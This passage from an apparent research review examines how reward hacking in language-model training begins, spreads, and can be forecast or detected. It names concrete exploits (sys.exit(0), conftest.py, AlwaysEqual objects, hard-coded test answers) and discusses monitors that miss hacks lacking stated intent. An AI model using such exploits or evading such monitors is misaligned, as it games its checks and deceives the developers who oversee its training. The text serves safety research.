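The trend in the estimates could be informative even if their level was wrong. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10 percent. It scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that an exploit type whose rate passed 10 percent had a steeper slope than one whose rate did not. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

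| Basis of the forecast | AUC, two checkpoints | AUC, three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes from the GPT-OSS donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Prefixes from the Qwen donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Prefixes from Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits, no reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

These scores come from only 6 positive and 10 negative cases. The group itself objects that the task mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not. Eight of the ten negatives came from models trained on other material, such as ordinary coding and mathematics. The other two were exploit types that stayed below 10 percent in the exploit-trained model.

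A forecaster could ignore the estimates and still reach an AUC of 0.90 just by knowing which model had trained on exploits. Predicting that every exploit will spread in that model and none will spread elsewhere ranks 48 of the 60 pairs of a positive and a negative case correctly and ties on the other 12. The perfect score from three checkpoints also required ranking the two negatives in the exploit-trained model below all six positives. A random order of those eight cases would do that one time in 28, so the perfect score is suggestive but weak evidence that the estimates add information.

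The choice of donor may also have made the forecast easier than it would be in practice. The donor and the subject both started as GPT-OSS-20b and were trained on exploits, so the subject was probably becoming more like the donor, which would raise the weights. Under reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own rollouts and might develop reasoning that the donor never writes.

The comparison also lacks a forecast based on the measured exploit rate. Plain sampling had already produced exploits in 0.45 percent of attempts by checkpoint 15, so that rate might have been enough to predict some of the outcomes without a donor.

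### Early hacks that looked accidental

The group also searched the reasoning behind successful exploits, sampled without borrowed prefixes, for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits searched | Share with no such words | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

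Most early exploits therefore looked accidental. The estimates were low because the donor's prefixes mentioned exploits from the start and so covered only the deliberate route, as in the worked example.

Deliberate hacks then grew much faster. If the searched exploits were representative, hacks without exploit-related words rose from about 0.28 to 1.1 percent of attempts between checkpoints 15 and 44, while hacks with such words rose from about 0.17 to 5.5 percent. A method that measures only deliberate hacks could therefore miss most early hacks and still predict which exploits would spread. Hard-coding similarly overtook accidental passes in the visible-test runs of Deng and colleagues.

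Some of these early hacks may not have been accidents. A model could reason that the expected answer arrives as an argument and that it can return it, knowingly using the loophole without writing any of the listed words. Two exploit types, hard-coded answers and stalled programs, often arose from poor code. The group left them out of its main analyses but doesn't say whether it left them out of the word search. If it included them, they may have inflated the early share.

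The two exploits found at checkpoint 1 are of types that the group classifies as requiring active reasoning about the flaw. The model may have treated the disguised hint as part of the specification and followed it, which would be neither an accident nor clearly an attempt to cheat.

Fine-tuning may also have produced part of the pattern. If the fine-tuning examples contained little reasoning, they would have changed the code the model writes sooner than its reasoning. Reinforcement learning acts on the whole rollout, so it might change the reasoning and code more closely together.

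### Prefixes that cover more kinds of hack

Other studies suggest ways to improve the estimates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often chat models give harmful answers, using a copy of each model with its activations altered to make refusals less likely. In one variant, the altered copy writes the first tokens and the original model continues, much as in reasoning interpolation. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, at rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Harmful answers may be easier to sample this way than accidental hacks, because they all involve complying with a request, which a single change to the activations can encourage.

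Angell and colleagues also blend the altered copy's predictions with those of the original model, which keeps the weights from becoming too large. In the worked example, a simple form of blending would be to draw half the prefixes from the model under study. No weight could then exceed 2, and finding an accidental hack would take about 20,000 attempts instead of 500,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, with a penalty for concentrating on a few ways of producing it. The training needs no examples of the event, only a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion, using models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times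 as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training the copy.

They warn, however, that the penalty can't recover routes that the training signal leaves out, and that steady weights in a sample don't prove that the sample covers every important route. For reward hacking, the signal should therefore favour code that beats the checker, whatever reasoning comes before it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extrapolation instead of reweighting. It estimates how likely each of many queries is to produce a behaviour, then uses how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries to forecast the risk at up to 1,000 times as many. A similar method might help find the training problems on which the first rewarded hack is most likely. Its forecasts would apply to a fixed model, though, so researchers would have to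 repeat them as training changed the hack rate.

### Monitors that wait for stated intent

A monitor that searched the model's reasoning for the same words would have missed 62.5 percent of the exploits at checkpoint 15 but only 16.7 percent at checkpoint 44. Testing such a monitor on a model that already hacks often would therefore overstate its usefulness for early warning. Late detection would matter in reinforcement learning because an accidental hack earns the same reward as a deliberate one. Stricter tests can catch both, since they check the program rather than the reasoning.

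*Is it Thinking or Cheating?* proposes another way to detect hacks when the model's reasoning looks innocent. The method cuts the reasoning short at different points to find how early the model could already earn the reward. It assumes that hacking takes less effort than doing the real task. An accidental hack at the end of a long, honest attempt may not fit this assumption, so this method could miss it too.

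The accidental early hacks can be reconciled with the finding by Beigi and colleagues that exploit reasoning appeared about 60 steps before sustained hacking. They date sustained hacking from a rate of 25 percent, whereas the mostly accidental exploits occurred at rates below 1 percent. Both results fit a sequence in which a model first finds hacks by accident, then learns to recognise them, and only then uses them often. Exploit reasoning would then precede frequent hacking but not the first hacks, which could arise by chance.

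The two studies measured different things, however. When Beigi and colleagues questioned their model directly, it revealed exploit reasoning that it had not always written down while coding. GPT-OSS might likewise have recognised some of its apparently accidental exploits if asked. To find out whether recognition comes after the first hacks, researchers could save every early hack from a reinforcement-learning run and ask the checkpoint that wrote it, and earlier checkpoints, why the program passes.

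## Whether the findings carry over to hacks that were never seeded

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew which exploits to look for. A developer training a new model does not, so it matters whether the results carry over to hacks that nobody planted. They could carry over in three ways: a model that learns one exploit may go on to use others, onset times from seeded runs may predict onset in unseeded ones, and a warning sign tuned on known exploits may also work on unknown ones. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, hacking can spread to new exploits that a warning sign tuned on the old ones misses.

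### Using an exploit that never earned a reward

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model at Anthropic to test whether auditors could find its hidden objective. They invented 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The supposed errors included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to Python code with camelCase variable names.

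The researchers fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 synthetic documents about these errors. On a multiple-choice test of the material, the model's average probability for the correct answer rose from 42 to 90 percent. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first on demonstrations and then with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. To produce the demonstrations, they told the model itself to maximise its reward-model score and to plan in a private scratchpad. They deleted the instruction and the scratchpad before training.

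Training never directly rewarded the model for exploiting the other five errors. To exploit them, the model would have to name a colour in Spanish answers, compliment the user in Chinese ones, end a poem with extra rhymes about the task, avoid mentioning climate change when discussing the environment, or end legal answers by urging users to call 911 if they witness a crime. The table shows how often the model did these things when it had the opportunity.

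| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After documents | 21% | 20% |
| After demonstrations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates aren't zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. After training, the model exploited the held-out errors more than twice as often as before, even though the simulated reward did not depend on them. In a version trained without the documents, the rate on the same five errors rose only from 17 to 20 percent, so the effect depended on the documents describing them. Two other ways of splitting the 52 errors gave similar results.

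The held-out errors weren't completely isolated from training. A few demonstrations exploited them by mistake, but this can't fully explain the increase in exploitation, which also occurred in a run without any demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, an answer that exploited both a trained and a held-out error could earn reward for the trained one, which would reinforce both. The researchers think the model tended to exploit the two together because it associated both with pleasing reward models.

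Another test used errors that appeared in neither the documents nor the later training. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered reward-model error, such as a preference for code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. In comparison prompts, the article attributed the same preference to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The original model and the one trained only on documents adopted the preference about equally often in both cases. After the later training, the model adopted it more often when the article attributed it to reward models, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

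Both tests show that a model can use an exploit that never earned it a reward. They don't test discovery, because the documents or an article had described every exploit to the model beforehand. To use an unseeded hack, a model has to come up with it, or at least recall it without such a recent reminder.

### New exploits on similar problems

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI came closer to testing whether models discover exploits on their own. It fine-tuned models for ten passes on 371 examples covering 13 of its 26 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. The new types were still partly disclosed, because each problem description contained a disguised hint.

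GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B found the new exploits about equally often when asked to look, but GPT-OSS used them far more often unasked. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. One of the few exceptions was a type called "mock functionality replacement", which both models could find only after fine-tuning. Learning some exploits therefore did little to help these models discover others, and in GPT-OSS it mainly increased the use of exploits the model could already find.

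EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains why it had so much trouble getting models, mainly smaller Qwen 3 models, to hack through reinforcement learning. If a rewarded hack on one problem doesn't make hacking more likely on the next, the model has to find each hack separately during training. But Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues got Qwen 3 models to hack readily through the `run_tests()` loophole, so the model family can't be the whole explanation.

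The environments probably matter at least as much. The `run_tests()` trick works on every problem, whereas each of EleutherAI's vulnerable checkers accepts only one type of exploit. If the 26 types were equally common, a given exploit would work on roughly 4 percent of the about 750 problems, so a model that learned one would gain little from trying it on other problems.

The ranking of the two families may also depend on the kind of training. In the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction, the GPT-OSS models did not start using hacks they had read about, even though reinforcement learning would have rewarded those hacks. GPT-OSS may generalise readily from examples of exploits but seldom produce a first exploit without examples.

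In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI again used different exploits for training and testing, with 14 types in the training set and 10 in the test set. It points out that the two sets were still closely matched in style, format and genre, since every problem was a programming question with a possible exploit. Success on such a test set is limited evidence about hacks in a different kind of task.

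### New exploits on different tasks

*Countdown-Code* tested a larger change of task. It took models trained on a number puzzle, where they could cheat by rewriting the checking program, and gave them HumanEval's Python problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A language model flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed value. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

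Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with such shortcuts rose from 4 to 41 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3 percent after the demonstrations and reached 17 percent only after reinforcement learning. The models' training on the puzzle had not involved this shortcut, and using it on HumanEval brought them no benefit.

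Part of the rise could come from the model getting worse at ordinary programming during long training on a number puzzle. Fewer honest solutions would then pass, so shortcuts would make up a larger share of the passing solutions. This can't easily explain the whole increase, because the number of honest passes would have to fall by about 94 percent for the share to rise from 4 to 41 percent without any additional shortcuts.

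Another experiment links the increase more directly to the reward for hacking. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a penalty for hacking the puzzle, and the strongest penalty lowered its HumanEval rate from 38 to 15 percent, removing about two-thirds of the increase over the original model. The rest may come from the demonstrations, which still contained hacks, or from other effects of the training. On a harder set of LeetCode problems, the penalty lowered the rate from 14 to 3 percent.

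Hacking can also spread beyond code. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin, Huang et al., 2026), training a model only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of code gaming, from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

This evidence makes it likely that a model that has learned to hack in one way will hack in others, although the extent varies widely between models. It is weaker evidence of when an unseeded hack would begin, because the models were tested after they had learned to hack somewhere else.

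### Seeding mainly shortens the search

Training can't reinforce a hack until the model has produced one. The time to onset therefore consists of a search, which lasts until rewarded hacks appear regularly, and a growth phase, in which training makes them more frequent. Seeding makes the hack more common at the start, which shortens or removes the search. Once rewarded hacks are appearing, the same algorithm and reward act on them whether or not a document had described them. The growth phase of a seeded run should therefore be a better guide to unseeded runs than the length of its search.

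The argument can be made exact for the simplest case. Suppose the speed at which the hack rate $h$ changes depends only on its current value, so that $dh/dt = f(h)$, as in both of the growth formulas discussed earlier. The number of steps needed to go from a rate of $a$ to a rate of $b$ is then

$$\int_a^b \frac{dh}{f(h)}$$

The starting rate doesn't appear in this expression, so a seeded run follows the same curve as an unseeded one but starts further along it. If the unseeded run takes 25 steps to climb from 5 to 50 percent, so does the seeded one.

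Seeding can greatly shorten the search for a hack. Suppose a training step has 256 rollouts and an unseeded model hacks once in 100,000 attempts. The first hack then appears after about 390 steps on average, and one run in ten waits at least 900 steps or so. If seeding raises the rate to one in 1,000, the average wait falls to about four steps. The real difference may be larger still, because a single rewarded hack often isn't enough to make the hacking rate start rising.

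A developer could therefore use seeded runs to estimate how much time remains once hacks become noticeable, but the runs would be almost no help in estimating how long training can go on before that point. They would also make onset look more predictable than it is, because the wait for a rare event varies far more between runs than the wait for a common one.

### Evidence for the argument

Lyu and colleagues provide the clearest support. In their main runs, seeded patterns became much more frequent after they had been rewarded 234 to 804 times. The original model produced such patterns so rarely that it would have received fewer than 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge had accepted every one. At that rate, it would need about 8,000 steps to collect 234 rewards. If the average rate were 2.6 times the starting rate, as in the fastest of the main runs, it would still need about 3,000 steps.

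The unseeded controls fit this estimate. Three runs against the most vulnerable judge ended after 300 steps without an onset of hacking. In a run against another easily exploited judge, only 5 of 76,800 responses matched any of the patterns. Seeding evidently removed a long search, but runs without an onset can't show whether an unseeded hack would have grown the same way.

One run hints that hacks that were never seeded need about as many rewards to take off as seeded ones. To check their method, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer not placed in the required box. The trained model began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, similar to the number for seeded hacks. The model was almost certainly unseeded, because the main seeded models would have produced that many unboxed answers within a few dozen steps at most. But this is only one run, and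 leaving out a box is easier to stumble on than most hacks.

Search also mattered in training the auditing-game model, where knowledge of a behaviour shortened the search only if it made the model more likely to produce that behaviour. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to associate the synthetic documents with a special tag, so that it wouldn't write similar documents unprompted. When they tried to skip the demonstrations, the model knew about the errors but exploited them too rarely in conversation for reinforcement learning to work well, so they had to repeat the document training without the tag. When they left out both documents and demonstrations, reinforcement learning taught the model little, although the reward still favoured the same 47 behaviours.

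*Countdown-Code* seeded the same hack in 5, 10 or 20 percent of the demonstrations. In all three small models, hacking began later in the 5 percent group. Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a hack rate of about 80 percent in every group, so the amount of seeding mainly affected how soon it got there, as the argument predicts.

The two Qwen models fit less well. At the lowest dose, hacking levelled off at about 19 percent in Qwen2.5-3B and about 40 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. At the higher doses, it reached 45 to 52 percent in both models. If seeding only moved each model further along a fixed curve, hacking should have levelled off at the same percentage at every dose. The dose must have changed something else, such as how well the models solved puzzles honestly or how easily a hack spread from one puzzle to another.

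Hacking returned quickly in the re-exposure test by Beigi and colleagues, mostly because the model skipped the period in which hacks were rare. This also fits the argument. But the model had already practised the hack for reward, so the result doesn't show that seeding with documents would leave the growth phase unchanged.

### How the growth phase could differ

A long search also gives the model time to improve at the real task. Training reinforces an accepted hack less when honest answers often pass, so it could reinforce a hack much more strongly at step 10 than at step 300. An unseeded hack that appears late might grow more slowly or never take over, even if the same hack grows quickly in a seeded run.

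The other patterns that researchers seed can also change how quickly a hack reaches onset. The main runs of Lyu and colleagues started from models seeded with 14 patterns, and the winning pattern earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times its starting rate, averaged over the time before onset. In the runs with only two patterns, the figure was 2.1 to 3.4. The number of rewards before onset was similar, but the winning patterns earned them faster in the two-pattern runs. A forecast based on the number of rewards would have carried over better between these two sets of runs than one based on the number of steps.

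Seeding can also determine which hack grows first. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the pattern that began to grow second eventually overtook the first. Its onset came 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first pattern's. The judge accepted this second pattern more often, but the model had produced it less often at the start. In a run seeded with one exploit, a better but rarer exploit might take over only after the researchers have stopped monitoring it.

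A growth time measured on one exploit can't be assumed to apply to another. In the experiments with biased judges, for example, the favoured words spread much faster than the three-part format. The argument compares seeded and unseeded runs with the same exploit, so it extends to a hack nobody has thought of only if we also assume that exploits resemble one another.

None of these studies tested the argument directly. A good test would use an exploit that an unseeded model can find within a training run of practical length, such as the `run_tests()` trick. Researchers would seed copies of the model with different doses, give the unseeded copies the same amount of unrelated text, and train them all the same way. They would then line up the runs at the point where the hack rate first stays above 5 percent and compare how many more steps each takes to reach 50 percent.

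The argument would be wrong for that model and exploit if the seeded runs consistently climbed twice as fast from that point, or if larger doses didn't shorten the time to reach 5 percent. A test that needs less compute could fit Deng and colleagues' simulator to seeded runs, enter an unseeded model's starting probabilities, and check whether it predicts the unseeded onsets.

### Warning signs when the exploit changes

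Beigi and colleagues tested whether their measurements track a model's switch from one exploit to another. They continued training three more copies of their main model from step 180, each with two of the three exploits blocked, without telling the copies about the change. The table shows how common the remaining exploit was 60 steps later.

| Exploit left open | Rollouts using it |
|---|---|
| AlwaysEqual object | 61% |
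| `conftest.py` file | 54% |
| `sys.exit(0)` | 49% |

For each exploit, the researchers also tracked how well the model could explain it when asked about finished solutions. In the three copies, this score rose before use of the exploit did, by 12, 15 and 17 steps. This measure of the model's reasoning gave some warning of which hack would come next, though less than the roughly 40 steps in the original run.

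The copies had already practised hacking for reward, so this was not when hacking first began. The researchers also needed a separate score for each exploit, which they could calculate only because they knew which exploits to ask about. A developer could use this method to watch for a return to one known exploit after blocking another, but not to watch for an exploit they had not listed.

The remaining exploit accounted for 85 to 91 percent of the hacks in each copy. If the blocks worked, the other 9 to 15 percent, or about 5 to 11 percent of all rollouts, must have passed the weak tests in some other way, perhaps by fitting those tests without solving the problem. The study's definition of a hack was general enough to include these cases without identifying the method used. They would be a good place to look for unseeded exploits and to check whether any of the scores had risen first.

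The combined PRIME score hardly changed even in a copy with all three exploits blocked, so a developer couldn't use it to determine whether the model was about to find a fourth exploit or had nothing left to exploit.

### Detectors tested on exploits they had not seen

Activation measures might generalise better, because researchers can fit them on some exploits and test them on another. The table compares the AUROC of the PRIME vectors on ordinary held-out examples and on held-out exploit families. AUROC is the same as the AUC used earlier, so 0.5 is chance.

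| Ability | Ordinary held-out examples | Held-out exploit families |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Predicting the tests | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning about an exploit | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Accuracy fell by only 0.04 in each case, so the vectors aren't simply detecting the name of a familiar trick. But the held-out families were excluded only from the data used to build the vectors. The model had trained in an environment that rewarded all three exploits, and the researchers had chosen them all in advance. The three exploits also work in much the same way, by interfering with a Python test harness.

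The vectors predict how highly a judge would grade the model's explanation of a finished solution, which is different from predicting whether a model will start to use an exploit. A stricter test would fit the vectors on two exploits in one training run, then use them to forecast when the model in another run would start using the third exploit, which it had never used before.

Detectors do much worse when the kind of hack changes. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, detectors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and a bias towards long answers, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer to or from code gaming. Training on code gaming also produced the strongest spread of hacking to other domains. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a list of known hacks, because hacking can spread to domains where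 a detector trained on the original hack works poorly.

Patching the exploits a detector finds could make the ones it misses more important. In Beigi and colleagues' branches, blocking two exploits shifted the hacking to the third. If a detector recognises most exploits and developers close each loophole it reveals, the remaining hacks will tend to be those it doesn't recognise. A stricter score for the task itself avoids this problem, but developers need to have such a score and keep it out of training.

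The auditing game also shows how a seed can make a hidden behaviour easier to find. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the training data all succeeded by finding synthetic documents about reward-model errors, and one researcher did so in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. An unseeded hack wouldn't leave documents explaining it, so even the successful teams might have struggled to find one.

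The game's format would still suit a test of early warning. One group could choose the loophole and train the model, while another group, told only the task, watched the checkpoints and predicted when hacking would start. This would test the monitors on an exploit they hadn't prepared for but that the first group could measure exactly.

### How realistic a seeded model is

The case for seeding is that ordinary models may already know about many hacks. If they do, an unseeded starting point would be artificial. *Countdown-Code* notes that earlier public work describes the strategies it studies, and such text can easily end up in pretraining data. Marks and colleagues similarly chose their scenario because they consider it a realistic threat that a model could already know about systematic errors in its reward and learn to exploit them.

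Seeding can also happen by accident, as when o4-mini produced unrequested hacks in the *Countdown-Code* demonstrations. A developer who trains a smaller model on a larger one's successful answers could pass on hacks in the same way. Runs seeded with a small share of hacking demonstrations may therefore be closer to ordinary practice than they seem.

One reason the findings may not carry over is that experimental seeds are far more concentrated than anything a model is likely to encounter by chance. Marks and colleagues used an average of about 10,000 documents per error. They trained the model on these documents in a separate phase after its normal training, and the documents openly discussed exploiting reward models. They list both features as limitations. In ordinary pretraining, a few descriptions of a hack would be scattered among vast amounts of unrelated text, and later training might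 make the model less likely to recall them.

Another weakness is that seeded exploits are often short and obvious, because researchers prefer hacks that a program can detect. *Countdown-Code* covers only hacks that a model completes in a single response, and warns that hacks spread over long interactions may behave differently. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, the exploits that appeared late were generally more complicated. If the same is true in reinforcement learning, experiments with simple exploits will tend to underestimate how long complicated ones take to appear.

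Seeded runs are most realistic for well-known tricks that work in many environments, such as `sys.exit(0)`, and least realistic for a flaw peculiar to one company's private environment, which no public text describes and a model can find only by trial and error. To estimate how much of a head start a model has on the well-known tricks, a developer can sample it in the new environment before training and count how often they appear. A developer can't count uses of a flaw that nobody has noticed, so the best available check is to score some rollouts with tests that the reward doesn't use.
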